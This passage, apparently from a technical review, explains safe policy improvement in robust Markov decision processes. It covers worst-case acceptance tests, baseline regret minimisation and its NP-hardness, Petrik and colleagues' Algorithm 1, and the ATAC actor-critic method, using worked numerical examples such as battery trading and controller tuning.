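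The L1 distance also doesn't account for which transitions are physically possible. The worst-case model can move probability to the worst next state even if the action can never reach it, unless the operator rules that state out. In the battery problem, only the price transitions are uncertain, which excludes models in which a new battery wears out overnight.

### A floor under the true return

The proof that the worst-case return is a lower bound takes one line. If the true model P* is in Ξ, it is one of the models over which nature minimises, so for every policy π

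min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π, ξ) ≤ ρ(π, P*)

When Ξ is a confidence set, it contains P* with probability at least 1−δ, and whenever it does, the floor holds for all policies at once. The operator can therefore search through any number of policies and still trust the worst-case return of the one selected as a floor on its real return. The ordinary simulated return has no such guarantee. If a missing variable or a faulty equation puts P* outside Ξ, the floor may not hold.

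A policy with a guaranteed minimum return can still be unsafe, because it can earn less than the baseline. In the two-action example, p is 0.55 in the simulator, its true value is 0.45, and the baseline always takes action 2. Suppose e is 0.2 for both actions. The probability of reaching the good state is then between 0.45 and 0.65 for action 1 and between 0.35 and 0.55 for action 2. The robust policy takes action 1, whose worst-case return is 2.13. Its true return is also 2.13, so the guarantee holds, but the baseline earns 2.61.

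### When to accept the robust policy

The standard remedy, which Petrik and colleagues set out as their Algorithm 2, is a test before deployment. The operator computes the robust policy π_R and deploys it only if

min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_R, ξ) > max_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ)

Otherwise the baseline stays. The right-hand side is the baseline's best-case return, and the operator finds it with the same method, except that nature now moves probability from the worst next state to the best. Whenever P* is in Ξ, a policy that passes is safe in the exact sense:

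ρ(π_B, P*) ≤ max_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ) < min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_R, ξ) ≤ ρ(π_R, P*)

In the example, the robust policy's worst case of 2.13 is below the baseline's best case of 2.61, so the operator correctly keeps the baseline. But the same test would reject many real improvements. With these error bounds, action 1 passes only if the simulator's estimate of p is above 0.6, which means a predicted gain of more than 0.95, half of the baseline's estimated return. Petrik and colleagues construct a small problem in which the test rejects even the optimal policy.

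They also bound how far the policy that emerges from the test can fall short of the optimum. Its loss is at most the baseline's own loss, and also at most

2γR_max/(1−γ)² · [ Σ_s u_π*(s) e_π*(s) + Σ_s u_π_B(s) e_π_B(s) ]

where the occupancies belong to the true model. In the earlier case of rare high prices, with an average error of 0.0145 for both the optimal policy and the baseline, the expression is 22, compared with 76 for the simulator's optimal policy under Theorem 8. Petrik and colleagues describe the new bound as the tighter of the two, but that depends on where the errors are. If the error is 0.1 everywhere, the expression is 152, twice the figure from Theorem 8, and only the baseline's own loss provides a useful limit.

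### Penalising uncertain actions instead

A cheaper method keeps the estimated transitions and changes the rewards. In the reward-adjusted MDP, every action pays a penalty in proportion to its error:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − γR_max/(1−γ) · e(s, a)

The operator solves this as an ordinary MDP, with no inner minimisation, and deploys the resulting policy only if its adjusted return exceeds the baseline's best-case return.

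The adjusted return is also a lower bound on the worst-case return over Ξ, because it subtracts the penalty at every visit, and the penalty equals the largest loss that one wrong transition can cause in the argument behind Lemma 10.

This floor can be far too low, because the penalty assumes that a wrong transition always loses as much as the largest possible value. With next-state values (10, 4, 0) and e = 0.2, the worst-case transition probabilities in the robust MDP lower the discounted value by 0.95. If R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the penalty for the same action is 3.8. Subtracting it in every period takes away a discounted total of 76, which puts the adjusted return below −20, the lowest possible return. With the battery model's γ of 0.9999, an e of 0.49 gives a penalty of about 4,900 times the largest reward.

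In the battery problem, the penalty would not affect the choice of policy. The error depends only on the price level, which the operator's trades don't change, so every policy incurs the same total penalty. The adjusted model therefore has the same optimal policy as the simulator but gives it a much lower return. Petrik and colleagues found in experiments that the reward-adjusted method could be extremely conservative.

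### Faster algorithms and continuous states

The reward-adjusted method's savings in computing time matter less than they used to. Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets in which nature has one budget κ per state to divide among the actions. Their method guesses a value for the state, then computes the smallest change to each action's probabilities that would lower that action's value to the guess. If the changes together fit within the budget, nature can keep the state's value from exceeding the guess, and the next guess is lower; otherwise, the next guess is higher.

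Suppose a state has two actions: the one above, worth 6.2, and another with estimated probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) over the same next states, worth 5.6. Lowering both values to 5.2 takes an L1 change of 0.2 for the first action and 0.08 for the second. A shared budget of 0.28 therefore gives the state a value of 5.2, leaving rewards and discounting aside. If nature could change each action's probabilities by 0.28 separately, the values would fall to 4.8 and 4.2, and the state would be worth 4.8.

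Sharing the budget across actions helps only if the total is small enough. With a shared budget of 0.56, the sum of the separate allowances, the state's worst-case value is 4.5. The operator gains when the errors of different actions are seldom large together, because the set of plausible models can then contain the true model with the required confidence on a smaller total budget.

For S states and A actions, one pass of the ordinary Bellman equation takes a number of steps proportional to AS². For a weighted L1 set, the method of Ho and colleagues takes AS² log S, whereas the best earlier method took AS³ log S. With 1,000 states, their method is about 1,000 times faster by this measure, which ignores constant factors and the time needed for extra precision. For sets that use squared distances, the number of steps is still proportional to AS³.

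These methods store a value for every state, which is impossible when the state is a robot's exact position and speed. The usual remedy is to fit a formula to the values. Combining this with the robust Bellman equation can make the errors grow without limit, because each robust update shrinks the largest error over all states but the fitting step controls only an average squared error. One earlier convergence guarantee required that no model in the set make any next state more than 1/γ times as likely as a reference model does. At γ = 0.95, that allows an increase of about 5%.

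Li and colleagues remove this restriction for sets built from a finite number of simulators, such as simulators of a robot arm with different joint frictions. In every state, nature chooses how to mix the simulators. The number of simulated samples their algorithm needs to come within ε of the best worst-case return grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many samples. Any error from the fitted formula adds to this gap. The result concerns only computation, so a small ε does not show that the mixtures include the real arm. The set is also rectangular, so nature can give a joint high friction in one position and low friction in the next.

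### Choosing among equally robust policies

Policies with the same worst-case return can still have different returns under every other model. Abate and colleagues give an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the unrewarded state, action 1 leads to the rewarded state with probability q and action 2 does so with probability 2q, where q can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, q is 0, so the agent never leaves the unrewarded state and every policy has a return of 0. For any other q, action 2 is better. At q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its return is 6.2, compared with 4.5 for action 1.

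Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. Their algorithm first finds the policies with the highest worst-case return, then keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values rise as the model moves away from the worst case.

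Tests of the idea used grids where an agent has to reach a goal and sometimes slips. Each move came in two versions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but only one version's chance could be lower. On a grid with 10,000 states, PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the better version in 21% of states when the model file listed that version last and in 85% when the file listed it first. Adding the best-case step raised both figures to 100% and increased the running time from about 50 seconds to 55.

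Abate and colleagues built the ties into these tests and left near-ties between policies to future work. Ties can also arise where data are scarcest. Once e reaches 2 for two actions in an (s, a)-rectangular set, the set includes a model that sends both to the worst state, so if their rewards are equal, their worst-case values are too. The best-effort criterion doesn't help there, because each action is better under some of the models. Breaking a tie also doesn't change the worst-case return, so it cannot make a policy pass the acceptance test if it would otherwise have failed.

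## Why compare the new policy with the baseline under the same model?

The standard acceptance test compares the new policy's return under its worst model with the baseline's return under its best, and the two models may contradict each other. In the battery problem, high prices might almost never arrive in the model used for the new trading rule but arrive often in the model used for the old one, even though both rules would trade in the same market. Petrik and colleagues propose choosing one model, calculating both returns under it, and then taking the difference.

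### The objective and its safety proof

Their problem, robust baseline regret minimisation, is

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

The operator chooses a policy that maximises the worst-case improvement in return over the baseline, with both policies evaluated under the same model in Ξ. Regret relative to the baseline is this improvement with the sign reversed, so the chosen policy also minimises worst-case regret. Regret against the best possible policy is a different criterion. If π_S is a solution and ζ is its worst-case improvement, then π_S returns at least ζ more than the baseline under every model in Ξ.

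The safety proof has two steps. The baseline itself scores zero, because the bracket vanishes under every model when π = π_B, so the highest score can't be negative. And if the true model P* is in Ξ, the true improvement is at least the worst-case one:

ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ≥ min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = ζ ≥ 0

When Ξ is a confidence set, π_S is therefore at least as good as the baseline with probability at least 1−δ, with no tolerance for even a small loss. The proof doesn't use the L1 distance, rectangularity or discounting, so it carries over to other settings. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the same argument to neural network models learned from logs, and *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (Zhang, Mattsson and Zachariah, 2024) applies it to controllers for physical processes.

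The new policy and the baseline both stay fixed while the model varies. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a recent version of the comparison. Planning a new policy for each model would show how well an operator who knew the model could do, but nobody can deploy that collection of policies as one policy.

### One uncertain state that both policies share

Petrik and colleagues use a two-state problem to show the difference from the acceptance test. In the first state, the baseline's action earns 0 and the alternative earns 1. Both lead to the second state, which has only one action. Its outcome is worth either 10 or −10 after discounting, and we can't tell which from the data.

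| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The acceptance test compares the optimal policy's worst case of −9 with the baseline's 10 and rejects the policy. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, since its worst case is −10. The joint comparison accepts the optimal policy because it improves on the baseline by 1 under both models. Robust planning also finds this policy, because its worst case beats the baseline's, so the loss comes from the acceptance test that follows.

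If the better action earned g instead of 1, the test would accept it only when g exceeded 20, the gap between the good and bad outcomes. The threshold grows with that gap, so the test can reject an arbitrarily large improvement that the joint comparison would find.

Any method that bounds the two policies' errors separately has this problem. The practical certificate of Zhu and colleagues subtracts an error bound for each policy from the improvement the learned model predicts. If the learned model gives the two outcomes equal probability, the predicted improvement is 1 and each error bound is 10, which leaves −19, so the certificate fails. Zhu and colleagues accept this conservatism because the smallest difference can be computationally difficult to find exactly.

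Comparing under one model helps only with uncertainty that affects both policies. In the earlier two-action example with e = 0.2, the rectangular set includes a model in which the probability of reaching the good state is at its lowest for action 1, 0.45, and at its highest for the baseline's action 2, 0.55. The worst-case improvement from switching is therefore −0.47, the same as separate comparisons would give, so the method keeps the baseline.

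Petrik and colleagues expect shared uncertainty to be common. In the battery problem, the operator's trades don't move prices, so the old and new rules face the same price process. The uncertainty may still not cancel completely, because the two rules may hold different amounts of charge when the price is high.

### Why a mixture can guarantee more than any single action

The best policy in the two-state problem is deterministic. Petrik and colleagues' Example 4 is a problem in which no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement but a randomised one does.

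At the start, the operator chooses between actions a₁ and a₂. Action a₂ ends the run with a reward of 2. The result of a₁ depends on which model is correct. Under model ξ₁, it leads to a second state, where the operator can end the run with a reward of either 2 or 3. Under model ξ₂, it ends the run with a reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted. The baseline takes a₁ and, if it reaches the second state, takes the reward of 2. An improved policy should take the 3 there, so the only remaining choice is between a₁ and a₂ at the start.

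| First choice | Return under ξ₁ | Return under ξ₂ | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁, then 3 if possible | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a₁ or a₂ with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic choice improves on the baseline under one model and equals it under the other. If the operator takes a₁ with probability q, the expected improvement is q under ξ₁ and 1−q under ξ₂. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 1/2, where both are 1/2. Intermediate models don't change this. If a₁ reaches the second state with probability t, the even mixture gains t/2 from a₁ and (1−t)/2 from a₂, a total of 1/2 for every t.

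Randomising helps because nature must choose the model before the operator draws an action. If the operator always plays a₁, nature chooses ξ₂, where a₁ gains nothing. If the operator always plays a₂, nature chooses ξ₁, where the baseline does as well as a₂. No model removes the gain from both actions, so mixing them keeps some gain under either model. Petrik and colleagues conclude that restricting the search to deterministic policies can reduce the guaranteed gain by an unbounded factor, since here it falls from 1/2 to 0.

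This differs from ordinary robust planning, where there is always a deterministic solution if the set is (s, a)-rectangular. The set in Example 4 is (s, a)-rectangular too, because only one action has an uncertain outcome. But the baseline takes that action, so the outcome affects the score even when the new policy avoids the action.

The example also shows that guaranteeing an improvement and guaranteeing a return are different aims. Ordinary robust planning chooses a₂, which returns 2 under both models, while the mixture may return only 1.5. An operator who needs a return of at least 2 should take a₂, whereas one who has to beat the old rule should prefer the mixture. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, an earlier version of the 2023 work, argue that it makes no sense to ask which criterion is better in general, because each is optimal by definition for its own guarantee.

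*Deep SPI* (2025) and Galesloot and colleagues describe another common formulation. It maximises the return under the estimated model while requiring the policy to be at most a chosen amount worse than the baseline under every model in the set. If that amount is zero, every mixture of a₁ and a₂ in Example 4 meets the requirement. With ξ₁ as the estimated model, the method picks a₁, which has a predicted improvement of 1 and a guaranteed improvement of 0. This policy is also safe, but whether it improves on the baseline depends on the estimate being right.

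### How much can the safe policy miss?

Petrik and colleagues' Theorem 5 limits how far π_S can fall short of the optimum. Its loss, ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*), is at most the smaller of

2γR_max/(1−γ)² · [ Σ_s u_π*(s) e_π*(s) + Σ_s u_π_B(s) e_π_B(s) ]

and the baseline's own loss. The two sums are the average errors that the optimal policy and the baseline would meet on the real system.

The cap at the baseline's loss follows from safety. For the other part, write G(π, ξ) for the improvement of π over the baseline under ξ. The baseline's return cancels when we subtract one improvement from another, so the loss of π_S equals G(π*, P*) − G(π_S, P*). Because P* is in the set, G(π_S, P*) is at least the worst-case improvement of π_S. That in turn is at least the worst-case improvement of π*, because π_S has the highest worst case of any policy. Hence

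loss ≤ G(π*, P*) − min_{ξ∈Ξ} G(π*, ξ)

The proof then lets nature choose separate models for the two policies, which can only increase the right-hand side:

loss ≤ max_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π*, ξ) ] + max_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π_B, P*) ]

Each bracket now compares one policy under two models from the set. Lemma 11 bounds both, and their sum is the expression in the theorem.

Choosing separate models gives up the benefit of the joint comparison. In the two-state problem, the improvement of π* is 1 under both models, so the bound before this step is 1 − 1 = 0, which proves that π_S is optimal. After this step, the bound is 20. Because of this step, Petrik and colleagues obtain the same formula for the policy from the acceptance test, even though that policy loses 1 in this problem and π_S loses nothing. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that the joint comparison is better.

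Theorem 5 does show which errors matter. The bound for the simulator's optimal policy, Theorem 8, multiplies the same factor by the largest error anywhere. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the factor is 760. An action that never appears in the log can have an error of 2, and a single such action raises the bound in Theorem 8 to 1,520. The same action has no effect on the bound in Theorem 5 if neither the optimal policy nor the baseline takes it. If the optimal policy takes it in states that make up 5% of its occupancy, the action contributes 76, and only the baseline's own loss then gives a useful limit. As with the acceptance test, weighting errors by occupancy helps only when the large errors are in states and actions that neither policy visits often.

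The weighted part also needs a lot of data to be informative. Two returns in this setting can differ by at most 40, so the two average errors must sum to less than 0.053. If the errors are equal, then for 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the counting formula requires about 72,000 records of each state-action pair that the two policies use.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the bound is tight with an example. Under the true model, the baseline returns 1 and the optimal policy returns 1 + 2ε, while under another plausible model both return 1 + ε. The optimal policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline is therefore zero, so the two policies are equally valid solutions, and choosing the baseline loses 2ε. If the optimal policy's return under the other model were slightly lower, its worst-case improvement would be negative and the baseline would be chosen over it, so the loss can occur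 even without a tie.

### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set. In the two-action example, suppose an engineer claims an error bound of 0.08 around the simulator's estimate of 0.55. Action 1 then reaches the good state with probability at least 0.51 and action 2 with probability at most 0.49, so switching has a guaranteed improvement of 0.09. But the true probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the switch loses 0.47. Comparing both policies under the same model doesn't help when every model in the set is wrong in the same direction.

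The reward must also be right. Petrik and colleagues assume that it is known and consider the extension to an estimated reward straightforward. For example, each model in the set can specify rewards as well as transitions, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' work, which leaves the safety proof unchanged. But an error in a reward that the operator treats as certain can do damage. If the operator sets the battery's cost of wear too low, a rule that trades more often looks better than the old rule under every price model. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.05 per period adds up to an error of 1 in the return.

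The method also needs the baseline's action in every state to calculate the baseline's return under every model. Sometimes a company has logs from its old system but no usable copy of the baseline policy. Galesloot and colleagues note that the company can then estimate the baseline from the data, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the recorded actions. The proof then compares the new policy with this approximation. If the approximation returns 90 and the real baseline returns 95, a new policy that returns 92 passes even though it is worse than the real baseline.

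The baseline can differ from the policy that produced the log. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with a row of five cells, where the agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. All the data come from a policy that goes left, while the baseline goes right. Methods that rely on the data alone go left, because that is the only reward the data support. Under a plausible model in which the right end pays 1, going left does much worse than the baseline, so the joint comparison copies the baseline and goes right. This requires no data about the right side, but the set of models must contain the true model and the policy class must include the baseline. If the class consists of small neural networks that can't reproduce the baseline, a score of zero may no longer be achievable.

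The comparison uses the same model for both policies but not the same sequence of prices, so the guarantee covers only expected returns, not the return in any single month.

Finally, the calculation must not overstate the worst-case improvement. An incomplete search over policies is harmless as long as the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero, but an incomplete search over models may miss one in which that policy does worse than the baseline. This matters in practice because the exact problem is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues replaced their infinite set of models with a sample of 1,523 when they tuned a proportional controller, which responds to an error by multiplying it by a fixed number K. When the baseline already had the optimal K of 0.5, their method chose a different value, which they attribute to the finite sample. Their formal guarantee is also weaker as a result.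 With 95% confidence, the new controller is no worse than the baseline, under an approximate measure of performance, for all but 1% of models drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

### When the answer is the baseline itself

If the set is wide, the highest worst-case improvement may be zero, and the method may return the baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives a precise rule for the simplest case, a single decision about whether to treat a person.

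This 2025 work assumes that hidden factors influenced who received the treatment in the past, so even unlimited records can only narrow the treatment's effect to an interval. The best rule is to treat if the whole interval is above zero, not to treat if it is all below zero, and to keep whatever the baseline did if it contains zero. An interval from −1 to 5 therefore leaves the baseline in place, although most of it is above zero.

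For problems with many states and steps, Xie and colleagues give a simple condition under which no improvement can be guaranteed. If the baseline is optimal under even one model in the set, no policy can beat it under that model, so no policy has a positive worst-case improvement. In Example 4, if the baseline had taken the 3 in the second state, it would have been optimal under ξ₁, and no solution would have been better than the baseline. The condition can easily hold in practice. If a company deployed the policy that was optimal in last year's simulator, it can't guarantee any improvement on that policy until new data rule out last year's model.

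Running the method again with π_S as the new baseline guarantees no further improvement unless the set of models has changed. If a policy beat π_S by some fixed amount under every model, its guaranteed improvement over the original baseline would exceed that of π_S by at least that amount. No such policy exists, because π_S already has the largest guaranteed improvement.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a result of zero means only that the set does not support a guaranteed improvement. The alternatives are not necessarily harmful. Keeping the baseline can also be much better than ordinary robust planning with the same data. In the controller experiment of Zhang and colleagues, 200 noisy measurements left so much uncertainty that the ordinary worst-case method chose a K close to zero, so the controller would hardly respond. The joint comparison, starting from baselines above and below the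 optimal K of 0.5, either kept the baseline's K or improved on it.

They then repeated a harder test 100 times, with six controller parameters to choose. With limited data, the ordinary worst-case controller scored about 0.4 on average, where 1 is a perfect match to the desired behaviour. The controller designed for the estimated model alone was slightly better than the baseline on average but varied widely between runs. The joint comparison produced a controller that beat the baseline in nearly every run.

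## Can robust baseline regret be minimised in practice?

No known algorithm solves the joint comparison quickly in every case. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and the operator only wants to know its worst-case improvement. Practical methods therefore approximate the problem. A method that underestimates the worst-case improvement is safe but may reject good policies, while one that overestimates it may accept a policy that is worse than the baseline.

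### One model for two Markov chains

Once a policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with no further decisions. In standard robust planning, nature chooses the worst transitions for one chain, and this problem is itself an ordinary MDP with nature as the decision-maker. The joint comparison involves two chains, and nature chooses transitions to make the new policy's return low and the baseline's return high. But in any state where the two policies take the same action, both chains must have the same transitions.

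Suppose both policies can reach a state whose outcome is worth either 10 or 0. The new policy reaches it with probability q and the baseline with probability b. The good outcome adds 10(q − b) to the improvement, so nature minimises the improvement by choosing the bad outcome if q > b and the good outcome if q < b. But q and b depend on nature's choices in other states, so the worst case can't be found one state at a time. In an ordinary robust MDP, the bad outcome is worst for any q, which is why the robust Bellman equation works there.

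Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by showing that any algorithm for it could also solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses, such as "a or b", and is true when every clause contains at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). No known algorithm solves every case of Boolean satisfiability quickly.

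A slightly simplified version of their construction has one uncertain state for each literal in each clause. Both policies take the same action in that state, and nature decides whether the literal counts as "used". The policies then take different actions with known results.

- The baseline checks the clauses. In each clause it visits the literals in turn until it finds a used one, then moves to the next clause. It earns 1 if every clause has a used literal and 0 otherwise.
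- The new policy checks for contradictions. For each variable, nature first declares a value. If the value is true, the policy visits every place where the variable's negation appears; if false, it visits every place where the variable itself appears. If it finds a used literal, the run ends with 0. If it finds none for any variable, it receives −1.

The lowest possible difference in return is −2, and nature can reach it only by choosing values that satisfy the formula. For example, in "(a or b) and (not-a or b)", nature could use a in the first clause and not-a in the second. The baseline then earns 1, but the new policy runs into a contradiction whichever value nature declares for a, so the difference is only −1. If nature instead uses b in both clauses and declares b true, both checks succeed and the difference is −2. Calculating the worst-case improvement would therefore also determine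 whether the formula can be satisfied.

Petrik and colleagues extend the result to the full problem by giving the baseline's actions such low rewards that the best new policy is obvious in advance, which leaves only the search over models. Their printed proof has a gap, because it gives the two policies different actions in the uncertain states. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, nature could then choose the two outcomes separately. If the policies instead diverge one step later, as above, the link between the chains is restored.

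### When the baseline's transitions are known

The difficulty disappears if the transitions of the baseline's actions are known exactly, so that e(s, π_B(s)) = 0 in every state. The baseline then has the same return under every model in the set, so subtracting that return doesn't change which policy is best. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. This is Proposition 7 in the paper by Petrik and colleagues, although the 2016 preprint prints "arg min" where the choice of policy should be an "arg max". The solution is safe without an acceptance test, because the baseline is one of the candidate policies and its return is certain.

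Algorithm 1, their practical method, applies this result even when the baseline's transitions are uncertain. It first changes the error function:

ẽ(s, a) = 0 if a = π_B(s), and ẽ(s, a) = e(s, a) otherwise

It then solves the robust MDP with the new error function. In each state, the resulting policy departs from the baseline's action only if an alternative looks better even under that alternative's worst plausible transitions. Petrik and colleagues justify ignoring the baseline's errors by arguing that the baseline often generated the log, so its actions should have the most records, and that errors affecting both policies similarly have little effect on the difference between them.

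Algorithm 1 finds the optimal policy in their two-state problem, because it treats the uncertain outcome that both policies share as known.

### Where the safety proof fails

The safety proof for the exact problem assumes that the true model is in the uncertainty set. Algorithm 1 uses a smaller set, which contains the true model only if P̂ is exactly right for the baseline's action in every state. An estimate from random data is almost never exactly right, so the true improvement can be smaller than the worst case that Algorithm 1 calculates.

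The failure can happen even when the errors are within their bounds. In a variant of the earlier problem, the return is still 4.74 times the probability of reaching a good state, but the two actions' probabilities are unrelated. The estimates are 0.60 for action 1 and 0.45 for the baseline's action 2. With e = 0.2 for both, the plausible ranges are 0.50 to 0.70 and 0.35 to 0.55. Algorithm 1 compares action 1's lowest plausible probability, 0.50, with the baseline's estimate, 0.45, predicts an improvement of at least 0.24 and switches to action 1. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55, the switch loses 0.24, whereas the exact method would have kept the baseline.

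Lemma 10 still limits the damage. Imagine a model that uses P̂ for the baseline's actions and P* for all others. Whenever the original error bounds hold, this model is in Algorithm 1's set, so the new policy π̃ is at least as good as the baseline under it. Replacing it with P* changes the return of each policy by a limited amount, which gives

ρ(π_B, P*) − ρ(π̃, P*) ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · (ē_π̃ + ē_B)

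Here ē_B is the average error of the baseline's actions over the states that the baseline visits, and ē_π̃ is the same average over the states that π̃ visits, counting only the times when π̃ takes the baseline's action. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and both averages at 0.01, the new policy can be at most 7.6 worse than the baseline. For 25 states and 4 actions, however, the counting formula requires about 500,000 records of each of the baseline's actions to reduce the error to 0.01.

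The average ē_π̃ also shows a risk in states that the baseline never reaches. A log from the baseline has no records of those states, so e is 2 there, but Algorithm 1 sets e to zero for the baseline's action. If π̃ enters such a state and then follows the baseline, its simulated return depends on transitions that nobody has observed.

Because Algorithm 1's set lies inside the original one, the worst-case improvement it calculates is never too low, so its result is an upper limit on the improvement that any policy can guarantee. If that limit is zero, the operator can stop searching for a guaranteed improvement. The standard comparison of the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case gives a lower limit. In the two-state problem, the limits are −19 and 1, and the true value is 1.

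In Example 4, only a mixture of two actions guarantees an improvement. Algorithm 1 always reports a guaranteed improvement of at least 1/2 in this example, but the usual robust solver returns a deterministic policy, which guarantees none.

### The experiments of 2016

Petrik and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 against the simulator's optimal policy, the robust policy with its acceptance test, and the reward-adjusted method. Their first problem represents customers of a website with a grid, whose 12 columns are stages of a visit and whose 3 rows are levels of something like satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column, but the row determines how often an attempt to change column fails, which is 90% of the time in one row and 20% or 30% in the others. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the row.

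The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, and the results are averages over 40 runs at each sample size. With few samples, the simulator's optimal policy could be much worse than the baseline. Algorithm 1 improved on the baseline and did significantly better than the other methods, because it kept the baseline's action where the model was poor. However, the averages don't show how many individual runs failed to beat the baseline, and even if all 40 had beaten it, a failure rate of up to about 7% would still be plausible at 95% confidence.

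The second problem is the battery with ten price levels. Algorithm 1 had the best average in most cases, but the averages come from only 5 runs, which give almost no information about rare failures. Even if all five had succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

The battery example also shows an inconsistency in the method. Algorithm 1 as printed treats the next price as certain when the operator follows the old rule and as uncertain when the operator departs from it. The operator's trades don't move prices, so departing from the old rule adds no price risk, but the algorithm still discourages changes at rare, high prices.

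### Three objections to Algorithm 1

Laroche and colleagues left Algorithm 1 out of their 2019 benchmarks for three reasons, mainly because it assumes that the baseline's transitions have no error. Their baselines give every action some probability in every state, so this assumption would make the error zero everywhere. The uncertainty set would then shrink to P̂, and the algorithm would return the simulator's optimal policy.

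That is correct for randomised baselines, but Petrik and colleagues define the algorithm for deterministic ones, where the assumption causes a different problem. A log from a deterministic baseline contains no other actions, so every alternative has an error bound of 2 and the algorithm will rarely leave the baseline. If the log does contain alternatives, another policy must have produced part of it, and the baseline's actions may be recorded no more often than the others. In the grid experiment, the baseline's action made up about a quarter of the records in each state. Battery-like problems avoid this dilemma because the outcome of one action can be worked out from records of another.

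Laroche and colleagues also objected that the method's high complexity makes it hard to run often enough to measure its safety. This is true of the exact problem but not of Algorithm 1, which solves a single robust MDP. In their own benchmark, they tested another method that also solves a single robust MDP, running it on 100,000 random datasets.

Laroche and colleagues' remaining objection was that a safety guarantee would require a conservative test, which always failed in their experiments. As printed, Algorithm 1 has no such test and therefore no proof of safety. Adding the standard test would bring back the problem that the joint comparison was meant to solve, so the objection is strong against any claim that Algorithm 1 is both safe and useful. It is a weaker reason for leaving the method out of a benchmark, since they reported results for two other methods whose tests also failed every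 time. Their alternative, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever data are scarce.

### A critic that favours the baseline

Algorithm 1 needs a table of states. Later methods use neural networks and approximate the same objective with a two-player game. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach relative pessimism because it maximises a policy's worst-case advantage over a reference policy. Their method, ATAC, uses two networks. The actor is the new policy, and the critic, f(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the actor afterwards.

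The critic tries to make the actor look worse than the policy that produced the log. It minimises

E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β · E[ Bellman error² ]

where the averages are over logged states and actions, and f(s, π) is the critic's average value for the actor's choices in s. The Bellman error is the difference between f(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It limits how far the critic can exaggerate, because values that contradict the logged rewards and transitions make it larger. The actor tries to maximise the first term.

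This avoids the problem of two chains by using the performance difference lemma. The lemma states that the improvement of π over the baseline equals 1/(1−γ) times the average of Q(s, π) − Q(s, a) over the baseline's states and actions, where Q is the true value of each action under π. If the baseline produced the log, those states and actions are already in the data. There is then no need to model how the baseline would behave under different transitions, and pessimism is needed only for the value of the new policy.

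The safety proof compares the critic's choice with Q. The Bellman error of Q is zero, so choosing f = Q would give the critic a total of (1−γ) times the true improvement. The critic minimises this total, so its actual choice gives a total no larger than that. The penalty is never negative, so removing it cannot increase the total. The actor is therefore maximising a lower bound on the true improvement. Copying the baseline makes this bound zero, so the best actor must do at least as well as the baseline. The proof holds for every β ≥ 0 if the critic's network can represent Q for every policy and the actor's network can represent the baseline. At β = 0, the method does not use rewards and only imitates the log.

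With N records instead of unlimited data, the guarantee allows a shortfall. One part shrinks like 1/√N, another shrinks like β/N, and a third depends on how well the actor was optimised. The shortfall corresponds to the tolerance ζ in the usual definition of safe policy improvement.

The theorem assumes that the critic reaches its optimum in every round, that the actor's update rule has a proven limit on its accumulated mistakes, and that each run uses an actor drawn at random from all the rounds. The software instead takes small gradient steps, with a learning rate 1,000 times higher for the critic to keep it near its optimum, and ends with a single actor. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser has no proven limit on accumulated mistakes for neural networks. They also chose β for each dataset by trying policies in the environment, which an operator with only a log cannot do.

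They tested ATAC on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On one dataset from a simulated walking robot, ATAC scored 92.5, against 14.8 for the policy that produced the log. In their results table, though, ATAC's final policy had a higher median score than the logging policy on only 14 of the 24 datasets. Of the ten shortfalls, two were small, and the other eight were on robot-hand tasks with logs from human demonstrations or from mixtures that included imitations of them. On one of these, ATAC scored 0.1 and the demonstrators 86.1. The researchers suspect that their networks couldn't represent the demonstrators' policy, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The other methods they tried didn't beat the demonstrators on these datasets either.

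### A learned model as the opponent

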